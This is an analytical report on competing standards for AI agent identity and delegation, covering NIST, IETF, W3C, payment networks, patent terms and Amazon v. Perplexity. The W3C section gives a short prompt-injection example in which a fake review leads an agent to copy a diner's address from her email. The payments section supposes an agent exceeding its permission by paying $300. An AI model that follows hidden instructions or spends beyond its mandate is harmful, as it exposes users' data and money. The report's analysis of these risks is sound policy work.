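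The best-known design of this kind for agents is probably KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System. Vouched, an identity verification company, gave it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry association, in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of support. A company can reach the first with the identifiers it already uses. The second adds signed delegation and revocation, and the third adds permanent audit records. Two companies could therefore both advertise KYA-OS even if only one could cancel a delegation.

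Signatures let a service check a chain without asking a central server, but they don't prove that the signer was a real diner with a working card. The payment service has to trust somebody to vouch for her. The announcement doesn't identify who would issue such credentials or run any registries. Identity verification companies are obvious candidates, and Vouched would gain customers if booking services required its checks.

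In early demonstrations, a shop could verify both the agent and the human buyer. That may reassure the shop, but it often needs less information. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that an agent can prove it has permission without revealing who gave it. In her example, someone's agent looks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline could sell that ticket without knowing most of this.

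| Design | Who has to run something | Who gains power over access |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Agent makers run identity systems, and services run authorization servers | Services that decide whose agents and grants to accept |
| Hardt's AAuth | Agent makers run identity servers, and other companies run person servers | Large person servers, and the services that choose among them |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | The business runs an authorization server | The business, which already controls its customers' accounts |
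| KYA-OS | Credential issuers, and possibly registries | Issuers that many services trust |

All of these designs still need the trust list. They differ mostly in whether it must name the agent's maker, the diner's person server or the company that vouched for her.

### Where the work went

According to the Internet Society, the IETF's session on 18 March 2026 aimed, among other things, to summarize work at the W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP (which writes mobile phone standards) and to find IETF groups that already dealt with agents.

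The Vienna session in July aimed to create a working group. Nine proponents, three of them from Huawei, asked in *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) for a group that would work on long-lasting connections between agents. They also wanted a framework through which an agent could establish its own identity and obtain narrowly limited tokens. They listed OAuth and WIMSE as overlapping efforts and promised to leave changes to existing protocols to the groups responsible for them. In the polls, most people wanted a group but rejected the proposed scope, so the session ended without agreement on a charter.

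Krishnan also listed an overlap with DAWN, a proposed effort on how agents find one another, known as discovery. Work on discovery can easily turn into a dispute about identity. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) explains that "finding an agent" can mean locating its address, verifying who is behind it, or deciding whether it has permission to act. A directory that only lists addresses has little power over access, but it becomes a trust list if it also vouches for agents. Agent Community has a stake in this, since it maintains its own discovery protocol and is organizing a bid to run the .agent internet domain.

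In November the OAuth and WIMSE groups met jointly in San Francisco. Flanagan reports that participants discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. This matters when an agent creates temporary helpers. If a thousand helpers share one identifier, a booking service can't block a faulty one without blocking the others.

The same IETF meeting included the exploratory session on auditing whose agenda barred draft solutions. The session, called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), covered a problem close to that of combining logs from several companies. It is unclear whether the session will lead to a working group.

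By December, AIMS was in an IETF working group and KYA-OS was at DIF. Hardt's AAuth was still an individual draft at the IETF, but Flanagan describes it as an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. In *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), its announcement of South's paper, the foundation had already warned that existing standards were not designed for long chains of agents across several organizations. AAuth is meant to fill that gap.

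Each proposal's venue makes sense because experts on that approach were already there. But a company with five standards engineers can follow all of these venues, while a restaurant association would struggle to follow one. Someone who wins an argument about privacy in WIMSE may also have to make it again at the OpenID Foundation and DIF.

### What developers use

In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Fraser Edwards (2026) compared the protocols' software downloads, programming activity and GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark projects they like, as of 19 November 2026. He found that developers have largely settled on MCP for connecting agents to tools and on A2A for connecting them to each other. For identity and delegation, he found many approaches and no clear winner. The most publicized protocols were often not the most used, so public announcements are a poor guide to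 which design is ahead.

Web Bot Auth had the most downloads among the identity efforts. But as Edwards points out, it answers a narrower question than the others.

Edwards has a commercial interest in the answer. He is chief executive of Authrty and of cheqd, which sells infrastructure for decentralized identity, and he belongs to DIF's working group on agents. This interest makes his finding that Web Bot Auth leads more believable, because Web Bot Auth uses neither decentralized identifiers nor verifiable credentials. His claim that these technologies are most relevant where the market is still open deserves more caution.

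The measures are also rough. In February 2026 A2A had about 21,900 GitHub stars, roughly 40% of MCP's total, according to the blog post *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026). Stars show that developers noticed a project, but not whether businesses such as restaurants accept bookings through it. Download counts are inflated, but they are somewhat better evidence of use.

### Harmful fragmentation or useful competition

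Kasselman and his co-authors complain that many teams are inventing new methods in isolation, unaware that older standards would work. They expect incompatible products and wasted work. Small companies would suffer most. If booking services split evenly among AIMS, Hardt's AAuth and KYA-OS, the two-person firm with a dinner agent would have to build all three, or build one and lose two thirds of the restaurants. Even the WIMSE group has had competing proposals. In February, Ni and Liu, two engineers at Huawei, submitted their own plan for agent identities, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (2026).

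Chains of agents make the problem worse, because a chain can cross from one design to another. Suppose the dinner agent uses Hardt's AAuth but the payment company accepts only ordinary OAuth. The booking service then gets its payment token without going through the diner's person server. The person server can't refuse or cancel the payment, and the payment is missing from its log.

There is also good evidence that competition has improved the designs. Karl McGuinness, an identity specialist, had praised AAuth as a better starting point than OAuth for agents but thought it lacked a lasting record of what the agent was supposed to accomplish. Hardt's next version added missions, and McGuinness (2026) withdrew the criticism in *AAuth now has a mission layer*. Kasselman and his co-authors also thank McGuinness for posts about missions, and their July draft has a section on the subject. Developers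 can now try either their approach, which translates a mission into ordinary permissions before the agent starts work, or Hardt's, in which the person server consults the mission at every step.

The rival camps also talk to each other. Hardt thanks Aaron Parecki of Okta, one of Kasselman's co-authors, for feedback on AAuth. Hardt and Meunier, a co-author of Web Bot Auth, wrote the draft on signature keys that AAuth relies on. These contacts make it more likely that the teams know each other's work, but they don't make the products compatible.

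But competition won't necessarily pick the best design. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* argues that the protocol that ships first usually wins, and Web Bot Auth shipped first among these designs. Booking services might settle for knowing which company sent an agent and never ask for proof that a diner approved the payment.

For now, competition between token designs is probably worthwhile. Few services depend on any of them, and nobody yet knows whether diners want a person server or whether permission should always narrow. Separate ways of cancelling a payment or recording who made it are harder to justify, because the diner gains nothing from them. The companies could agree on a common cancellation message and a minimum log entry without first agreeing on a token.

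## Governments, the W3C and payment networks in 2026

A government agency could bring the rival camps together to agree on a cancellation message or a minimum log entry. In the United States that would probably be NIST, which began work on agent identity in early 2026. The W3C also wants a larger role, and card networks can write rules about agents into contracts that businesses already have to accept.

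### What NIST has started

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency worries that people won't adopt agents if they distrust them or the systems don't work together. It plans to support open-source protocols and industry's own standards, and to pay for research on agent security and identity.

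NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme's page, offers only "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards. NIST doesn't intend to write the protocols itself. A partner agency, the National Science Foundation, funds open-source projects, including agent protocols. That funding might do more for outsiders than the guidelines will, for example by supporting a volunteer who wants to become an MCP Maintainer.

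Twelve days earlier, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a more specific project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. Engineers there would build examples from products already on the market and publish a guide to what they built. The proposed examples are agents that manage calendars and draft documents for office staff, agents that analyse security information, and agents that help write and release software.

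In all of these examples, the agent works inside an organization that controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the first phase, though they may take up public-facing and personal agents later. To a booking service, a stranger's dinner agent is an external agent of this kind. Starting inside companies is sensible for a laboratory, because an employer can decide alone which agents to accept. But it postpones the harder question of who should decide when the agent, the website and the payment service belong to different companies.

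The draft lists standards to try, including MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login system built on OAuth) and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Two others help companies create and remove accounts and write detailed access policies. Web Bot Auth isn't on the list, and Hardt had not yet posted a draft of AAuth. The draft invites other suggestions and includes NIST's usual disclaimer that naming a commercial product is not an endorsement.

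Buyers may treat a place on the list as an endorsement anyway. The consultancy IDMWORKS reports that by early 2026 companies had begun to mention MCP compliance in requests for bids. It attributes this to a wish to avoid depending on one vendor, not to NIST, but a government guide built around MCP would give buyers another reason to ask for compliance. The two Anthropic employees who have the final say over MCP would then also decide part of what suppliers must build.

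The paper asks the public some questions that bear on who gets power over agents. One is whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizations, and how anyone would enforce that. Tying it to hardware would give device makers the kind of influence Apple has over its access tokens. Tying it to organizations could exclude hobbyists. The paper also asks how to link an agent to a human who approves its actions, and how to prove afterwards that the human did. It doesn't ask who should keep a list of acceptable agents, or where a developer could appeal a refusal. A public system would need answers to both questions, although a company's own IT department can manage without them.

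### What the public comments asked for

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session by one of the paper's authors. Galluzzo describes the responses as coming from across industry, but it is unclear how many came from consumer groups or independent developers.

Several respondents published or described their comments. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, argued that asking a person to approve every interaction won't scale. It wanted each agent to have a lasting identity tied to an organization and a set of understandable permissions for specific purposes. Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, wanted every action to be traceable to the verified human or organization that authorized it. The password company 1Password favoured authorization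 that adapts in real time as an agent's behaviour changes.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition, an advocacy group, told NIST that online commerce needs reliable ways to distinguish humans, authorized agents and malicious bots. In response to NIST's separate request for information on agent security, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. The blog astral100 accepted the focus on companies but asked NIST to add decentralized identifiers.

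Like GoDaddy, many of these respondents sell something close to what they recommend. They may still be right, since people who build identity systems are most likely to know where those systems fail.

Traceability also needs a clearer definition than "every action". Consumer Reports could keep a sealed record linking its price-checking bot to the staff who sent it, and open the record if the bot caused damage. The shop wouldn't learn who was checking its prices. Requiring every request to carry the same information would also make the bot's actions traceable, but the shop could then block the bot at once and ruin the test.

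### NIST's advice so far

In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of 27 August, Fisher and Galluzzo drew on the comments to warn against habits that have troubled identity systems for decades. People share their passwords with agents. Developers give agents keys that work for months and give access to far more than the task requires. Agents that run on someone's own computer often use that person's account, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent deleted a file.

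The post recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. According to the post, this is harder to arrange for consumers than for employees, because a website has little or no control over the identity of a visitor's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the visitor. Consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. This is a practical argument for permits like those in AIMS and AAuth, though not for either design in particular.

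Fisher and Galluzzo are also sceptical of asking humans to approve everything. Attackers already flood people with login prompts until they accept one out of exhaustion, and an agent that asks for approval too often could lead its user to click "allow" just as carelessly. One remedy the post mentions is a "flight plan" that the user approves before the agent starts. Hardt's missions use a similar idea.

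Booth and three co-authors continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Like the August post, it appeared on NIST's cybersecurity blog. Companies don't have to follow the blog posts or the draft concept paper, and they wouldn't have to follow the practice guide if NIST publishes one.

The government could still make some of this advice binding on its own suppliers through purchasing contracts. It also has its own reasons to want a common system. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that government agencies had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents. If agencies chose a system together, their suppliers might well offer the same product to other customers.

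### Accountability, speed and national interest

NIST's process is more open than most of its rivals'. Anyone could comment on the concept paper for eight weeks without paying dues or following a mailing list. The comments are also subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act.

This openness gives commenters little control. Voluntary guidance gives them much less to challenge in court than a binding rule would. A small developer who lost business because buyers insisted on NIST's examples would have to complain to the buyers, who could say they had only followed good practice.

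NIST also moves slowly for this field. In November, nine months after the concept paper, Galluzzo's session notice still described the laboratory project as planned. In the meantime, MCP's maintainers had published a major revision, A2A had moved to a new foundation, and the IETF had adopted a draft for Web Bot Auth. Reading 600 responses takes time, and the delay may have improved the project. But if NIST turns to consumers' agents only after it has finished with companies' internal ones, websites and card companies may already have settled most of the practical questions.

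Political control is a harder problem, because NIST isn't free to choose its own mission. According to its announcement, the initiative should spread the benefits of agents around the world, but it also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Other governments are unlikely to see an agency with that aim as neutral. The W3C and the IETF have many American participants, but neither has American dominance as a stated purpose.

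If countries respond by favouring their own systems, the visitor to Shenzhen may need an agent that can present one kind of permit at home and another in China. A large company could support both, but the two-person firm might serve only one country, and its customers would need another agent when they travel.

A standard built around American companies could also fit other places badly. In the W3C's strategy paper, Le Hegaret cites a finding by Ruishu, a Chinese security provider, that agents' share of traffic on its network rose from below 1% in early 2025 to between 8% and 12% by mid-2026. That isn't directly comparable with DataDome's 1.7%, but it suggests that some of the heaviest use of agents may be outside the markets NIST knows best.

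### The W3C makes its case

The W3C's Strategy Team finished that paper on 20 October 2026, in time for the organization's main annual meeting. Le Hegaret writes that the W3C "needs to position itself as the venue" where AI companies and the rest of the web discuss agents and develop standards for them. This suggests that the W3C wants that role but doesn't yet have it.

Its claim depends on how agents reach services. Le Hegaret thinks MCP is unlikely ever to reach as many services as websites do, though a year earlier many people expected agents to bypass web pages and connect through MCP and similar interfaces. Browsers can already log users in, confine untrusted code, keep a user's identities on different sites apart, and let a human take over. Every major AI platform now has a browser that an agent can drive. If Le Hegaret is right, the diner's agent will mostly use the restaurant's ordinary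 website and the W3C's work will matter a great deal, but the Agentic AI Foundation's projects will matter more if booking services adopt MCP instead.

The W3C would need support from only a few companies to change how most browsing agents behave. On HUMAN Security's network in June 2026, Comet generated 47.6% of agent traffic, Claude 20.8%, Atlas 16.5% and ChatGPT Agent 7.0%. Perplexity makes Comet and OpenAI makes the last two, so three companies accounted for about 92%. If one or two of them refused a rule, much of the traffic would be outside it. These figures come from one vendor, and the market changes quickly.

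The paper's concerns go beyond identification. A browser normally stops one website from reading what the user does on another. An agent can break that separation without any malicious program, because it reads text from many places and may follow instructions hidden in it. For example, a fake restaurant review could tell the agent to copy the diner's address from her email into a booking form. A signature on the agent's requests would not prevent this, because the request does come from her agent. An access standard that made it easier for agents to log in everywhere could make the damage worse.

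As next steps, the Strategy Team proposed requirements for agents, paired with requirements for users, and actions for the W3C's security and privacy groups. These were early recommendations for members and the public to discuss, and the W3C's members had not agreed to any of them when the team published the paper.

### Who a user agent works for

Two days later the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which advises on the design of the web, published a more pointed document, *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026). It defines a user agent as software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user. Browsers are the usual example, but the definition also covers AI systems that summarize pages, help people use websites, or act on them automatically.

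A user agent owes its user three duties: protection, honesty and loyalty. Yasskin and Capadisli expect communities to work out the details together and build them into standards. Their general rule is that a user agent puts its user first when her interests conflict with someone else's. In the dinner example, protection would mean keeping her card details away from a fake restaurant. Honesty would mean telling her, before she agrees to the deposit, that it is non-refundable. Loyalty would mean recommending the table that suits her even if another restaurant pays the agent's maker a commission.

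The booking service's own agent wouldn't owe her these duties, because it works for the booking service. The line is harder to draw inside a single product. Yasskin and Capadisli allow an application to act in its own interest when it shows its own content, as long as users can clearly tell this part from the part that browses the web. If the difference is too small, they expect the whole application to follow the duties. AI assistants often put the company's own offers and results from other websites into the same conversation, so an assistant that mixed them might owe users these duties even when showing the company's offers.

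The document is a Group Note, which neither the W3C nor its members endorse, and it carries no patent commitments. One editor, Yasskin, works for Google, and the other, Capadisli, is an invited expert. Google makes a browser and AI agents and earns much of its income from advertisers, so a real duty of loyalty would constrain Google as well as its competitors. But no one, including Google, has promised to obey it. An agent that connects to a restaurant only through MCP might also fall outside the definition, because it never visits a website.

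### Access rules and loyalty

A website can require things of an agent without making it act against its user's interests. Browsers, for example, have long passed on passwords and payments when a site asks for them. A conflict arises when a site won't let the agent in unless it gives something the user doesn't want it to give.

| What the booking site requires | What a loyal agent could do |
|---|---|
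| A signature from the agent's maker | Usually comply, since it reveals little about the diner |
| The diner's login | Ask her, as a browser would |
| A lasting code that stands for the diner | Tell her, and look for sites that don't demand one |
| A promise not to compare prices | Refuse, or tell her what she would lose by agreeing |

Even the first row has exceptions, such as Consumer Reports' price-checking bot. A loyal agent would have to leave its requests unsigned, and some sites might then refuse them.

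Refusing the last condition isn't always loyal either, because the diner may care more about getting a table than comparing prices. Browser makers faced the same choice with EME. Each had a good reason to accept a DRM module, even if viewers as a group would have been better off if every browser had refused.

This is the best argument for putting the duties into a shared standard. If one agent refuses to give up price comparison, the booking site loses a few customers and the agent's maker loses more. But if all the main agents refuse, the site has to drop the condition or turn away most of its agent traffic. With a standard, each company could know what the others intend to do, which isn't possible with a Note that nobody has endorsed. Competitors who agreed on terms for dealing with websites would, however, need to be careful about antitrust law.

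Yasskin and Capadisli do recognize that user agents choose which features to implement, so an agent's maker can decline to support a signal it considers harmful. It will do so more readily if its users can easily switch to another agent and the websites they want don't already require the signal.

### Rules by contract

Card networks can bind banks and businesses to a rule without a law or a vote. Suppose the dinner agent pays the $30 deposit by card. The diner's bank and the restaurant's bank have both agreed to the network's rules, and the restaurant accepted many of them when its bank agreed to process its payments. A restaurant that rejects those rules can't take the network's cards.

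If the diner disputes the charge, her bank can reverse it, and the restaurant can contest the reversal with evidence. The network's rules determine what evidence counts and which bank bears the loss. That bank's contract with its customer determines whether the customer must reimburse the bank. A bank can stop processing payments for a restaurant that attracts too many disputes, and a network can penalize or expel a bank. These contracts specify liability and exclusion in much more detail than any of the token designs.

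Agents make the disputes harder. Suppose the agent misreads the restaurant's terms and pays $300. American law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, but a charge doesn't count as unauthorized if the person who made it had real or apparent permission. The diner gave her agent permission to pay a deposit, but not this one. It is unclear how courts would treat software that exceeded its instructions, so the contracts and the companies' willingness to give refunds may matter more than the statute.

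Better identification could help either side. NIST's August post notes that financial transactions need records strong enough that a party can't later deny what it did. Such a record would protect the restaurant from a diner who ate the meal and then falsely blamed her agent. It would also make it harder for a diner who clicked "allow" without reading to get her money back, and the same post expects careless approvals from people who see too many prompts.

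Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are schemes for purchases by AI agents. A signature can help a shop recognize an agent, but it can't determine who should pay for the agent's mistake. If a network also required agents to get its approval, a small developer would have to accept whatever conditions and appeal process were in the network's contract. A phone company that loses its permission to sign calls can at least appeal to a federal regulator.

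The FIDO Alliance is the industry association behind passkeys. According to NIST's August post, it is looking at ways to give agents their own authenticators, tied to their users' identities, so that people no longer have to share passwords. The work is still at an early stage. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists FIDO and GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, among the organizations building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. A restaurant could use a company identifier to find out which firm is responsible for an agent.

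A card network can set contract terms for an agent that pays a deposit, but it has little control over one that reads menus, archives pages or checks prices without buying anything. HUMAN Security found that 79% of agent visits landed on product and search pages.

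## Patent and licence terms for agent protocols at the end of 2026

Card networks bind restaurants by contract, but a developer who builds a dinner agent from a published specification usually signs nothing. Whether somebody can later charge the developer for using a patented method depends on what the specification's authors promised. None of the main agent protocols comes from the W3C, whose members promise free patent licences to everyone. The terms elsewhere vary a lot:

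| Specification | Who is bound | When the commitment starts | Royalty-free? | Covers software written afresh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Contributors | When the project includes their contribution | Yes, under Apache 2.0, but some older contributions have only the MIT licence | Uncertain |
| A2A | Contributors | When the project includes their contribution | Yes, under Apache 2.0 | Uncertain |
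| Web Bot Auth, and the WIMSE and OAuth drafts | IETF participants who know of a relevant patent, and only to disclose it | When they contribute or join the discussion | Not required | Only if the patent's owner agrees |
| OpenID Foundation specifications | Everyone who signs up to the working group | When the foundation approves an implementer's draft or final version | Yes, through a promise not to sue | Yes |
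| FIDO specifications | FIDO members | When FIDO approves the specification | Yes, between members | Yes for members, less clear for others |

FIDO has described its patent promise as one that members make to each other, so a two-person firm outside the alliance can rely on it less. This matters little for agents so far because FIDO's work on them is at an early stage.

### What Apache 2.0 covers

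Google released A2A under the Apache License 2.0. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began under the MIT licence and started to switch to Apache 2.0 when it moved to the Linux Foundation. Under MCP's governance rules, contributors keep their copyright but must license new code and specification text under Apache 2.0. *MCPがApache 2.0へのライセンス移行を開始した*, a blog post by koic, quotes the project's notice, which shows that the project still needed consent from some earlier contributors. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so a developer can't count on having permission to use them, though a court might infer it.

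Under Apache 2.0, each contributor licenses the patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or combined with the work it joins. Others may make, use and sell "the Work" without paying. These terms are clear enough for software. If Google contributes code that checks tokens, anyone can run that code without worrying about Google's patents on it.

The licence is harder to apply to a specification than to code. A paragraph that describes how to check a token doesn't check any tokens, so it is debatable whether the paragraph infringes a patent. A new program that a developer writes from the paragraph may not count as "the Work" or as a version of it. The developer could reply that a licence to use a specification is pointless if nobody may implement it, and a judge might well agree. But a two-person firm can't afford a lawsuit to find out. It would be safer to build on MCP's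 official development kits, since their licence clearly covers their code.

The grant also covers only what a company contributed. If a Core Maintainer votes for someone else's proposal, that vote does not license the employer's patents on it. An engineer who contributes in a personal capacity might not bind an employer either, because contributors can license only the patent claims they have the right to license.

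The Linux Foundation has a separate licence for this problem, the Community Specification License. Each contributor licenses its essential patent claims for implementing the specification, including approved parts that others wrote, whether or not the developer copied any code. Contributors have a limited time to exclude patents they name. Developers who implement the specification under this licence must license their own essential claims in return. The MCP project could have used this licence but chose Apache 2.0 for both its specification and its code.

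The OpenID Foundation gets a similar result by having everyone who signs up to a working group promise not to sue people who implement an approved specification over essential patent claims, even if someone else wrote the part those claims cover. If Hardt's AAuth became an OpenID Foundation specification, developers would get better patent protection than they have while it is an individual draft at the IETF.

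A company with thousands of patents may want its lawyers to review them before it joins a group that requires broader promises. Under Apache 2.0, the same company can fix one paragraph of MCP and license only its patents on that paragraph. This probably helped MCP attract contributors quickly.

### A patent on checking tokens

Suppose a company has a patent on a way to check that a payment token allows no more than the diner originally approved. A protocol then requires this check, and the two-person firm writes its own software to perform it. The firm's position depends on what the company did while others were writing the protocol:

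| Terms | The company contributed the check | It took part but kept quiet | It stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Free licence for the contributed work, but the firm's own code may fall outside it | No licence | No licence |
| Community Specification License | Free licence that covers the firm's code, subject to the exclusion rules | No licence, unless the company contributed something else or implements the specification under the same licence | No licence |
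| IETF rules | Must disclose the patent, but may charge | Must disclose a patent it knows of if it tried to influence the discussion, but may charge | No duty |
| OpenID Foundation promise | Can't sue the firm once the foundation approves the specification | Can't sue the firm either, unless it left before approval | Can sue |
| FIDO promise | Can't sue if the firm is also a member | Can't sue if the firm is also a member | Can sue |

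The IETF doesn't require a company to disclose its patents if its engineers only read the mailing list. A company that breaks a disclosure rule may lose the ability to enforce the patents it hid, as well as damage its reputation. Qualcomm took part in the group that wrote the H.264 video standard, didn't disclose two of its patents, and later sued Broadcom for infringing them. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Qualcomm couldn't enforce those patents against products that used the standard.

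Five years earlier, though, the same court had cleared the chip designer Rambus in a similar dispute, partly because the standards body's disclosure policy was too vague. Apache 2.0 contains no duty to disclose patents, so the two-person firm would have a weaker argument against a company that kept quiet about its patents while others wrote MCP.

Standards bodies can do little about a patent holder that doesn't join. A firm that needs the patented method can pay for a licence, find another way to perform the check, or challenge the patent. A challenge might succeed, because engineers have published methods for limiting OAuth tokens for more than a decade, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court made it easier to invalidate patents on abstract ideas carried out by computer. Public drafts also help, since a company can't validly patent a method that someone else has already published.

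It is unclear whether anyone owns a patent that developers of these protocols can't avoid. The IETF publishes the disclosures it receives, but a short list wouldn't show that few patents apply, because participants don't have to search for patents and outsiders don't have to report any. Even a thorough search at the end of 2026 would miss many of the most relevant applications, because patent offices usually keep applications secret for about 18 months. An application filed in June 2025, soon after Cloudflare published its design for Web Bot Auth, might not have become public until December 2026. One filed in April 2026, when Hardt posted the first draft of AAuth, would normally stay secret until October 2027.

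### Names, certificates and keys

Trademarks can still make it hard for a developer with every patent licence to sell an agent. Apache 2.0 gives almost no right to use a project's name, and LF Projects publishes separate rules for MCP's trademarks. A firm can generally say that its agent works with MCP if that is true, but it can't imply that the project has approved the agent.

Certification would make the name more valuable. FIDO and the OpenID Foundation both test products, charge fees and let those that pass carry a certification mark. The fees matter little as long as the mark is optional. If the main booking services accepted only certified agents, the two-person firm would have to pay before it could sell anything, and many hobbyists would be shut out.

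Companies can also refuse to issue a key or to accept one. A free patent licence would not have helped Maddock get Widevine into Metastream. American antitrust law seldom forces a company to deal with a competitor, so a developer who is refused usually has to appeal to the same company.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Lawsuits over access are a more serious threat, and the most important one so far concerns an agent that Perplexity wouldn't identify to Amazon. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI feature called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow such products in its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to send a user agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

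In the *Demand to Cease and Desist* (31 October 2025), Amazon's lawyers accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's store. They cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon sued in November.

Such letters can have legal force. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given it permission. In March 2026 a district judge ruled similarly for Amazon and barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused that order before it took effect. The court threw the order out on 4 August.

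The decision depended on how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out:

1. A customer asks the Assistant to buy something.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The customer's computer carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

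The judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since it rested partly on the chance that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price.

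On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Civil liberties groups had sided with Perplexity because they were concerned about more than shopping. The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in a brief, described in the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalists and researchers. Consumer Reports could have faced the same risk if it had kept checking a shop's prices after the shop told it to stop. EFF also filed a brief and welcomed the result.

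The ruling interprets only one element of two hacking laws at an early stage of the case, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow it. Cooley's lawyers point out that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

That second exception creates a problem for Web Bot Auth. Agents that run on their maker's servers are the easiest to identify with a signature, because the maker can guard the private key. But those servers contact websites directly, so the ruling protects their owners less than it protected Perplexity. An agent that works through the customer's own browser has more legal protection but is harder to identify reliably. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to prefer a design in which signing is harder, although the judges weren't trying to discourage signatures.

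### Terms of service

The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and Amazon soon did. On the evening of 20 September 2026, it began blocking Meta's Muse agent after Meta refused to take Amazon out of the product. It told customers that unauthorized agents violated its Conditions of Use. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law more than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

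Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, seemed to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalized parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see people's passwords. Better protocols could largely resolve the first two complaints by giving the agent a signature and replacing the password with a limited token. They can't resolve the third, because a perfectly identified agent would still skip the recommendations that Amazon wants its customers to see. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

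An Amazon spokesperson argued that agents should respect a business's decision not to take part, and compared Muse to a food delivery app that takes orders for restaurants. The comparison is partly fair, because a restaurant can suffer when an app it never agreed to work with sends it bad orders. But a customer who uses Muse already has an Amazon account and could place the same order by hand.

Earlier cases suggest that a site's terms bind people with accounts much more firmly than people without them. LinkedIn's CFAA claims failed to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but in 2022 a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2024 another judge ruled against Meta because its terms didn't prohibit Bright Data from collecting public information while logged out. A price-checking bot without an account is therefore in a better legal position than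 a diner's agent that logs in as her, although the site can still block both.

It is less clear whom a website would sue. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's customers, since it is now they who accessed Amazon, and they agreed to its terms. Amazon has little reason to sue its own shoppers, but it could close their accounts. It could also claim that an agent's maker induced customers to break their contracts. A small developer might give up after the first threatening letter, even if the claim was unsound.

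### Signature checks as digital locks

Signed identity could strengthen these legal threats. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) starts from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court said that liability under the CFAA depends on whether a gate is up or down. Robots.txt and user agent strings don't work as gates. But if a website admits only agents with an accepted cryptographic credential, an agent that forges one or bypasses the check has plausibly passed a closed gate. Srinivasan thinks the same reasoning could apply under section 1201, the American ban on breaking digital locks.

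In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI broke section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, because the file doesn't control access to anything. A signature check that turns visitors away, by contrast, does control access. Reddit and Google have also sued under section 1201, accusing companies of evading technical barriers to scrape search results.

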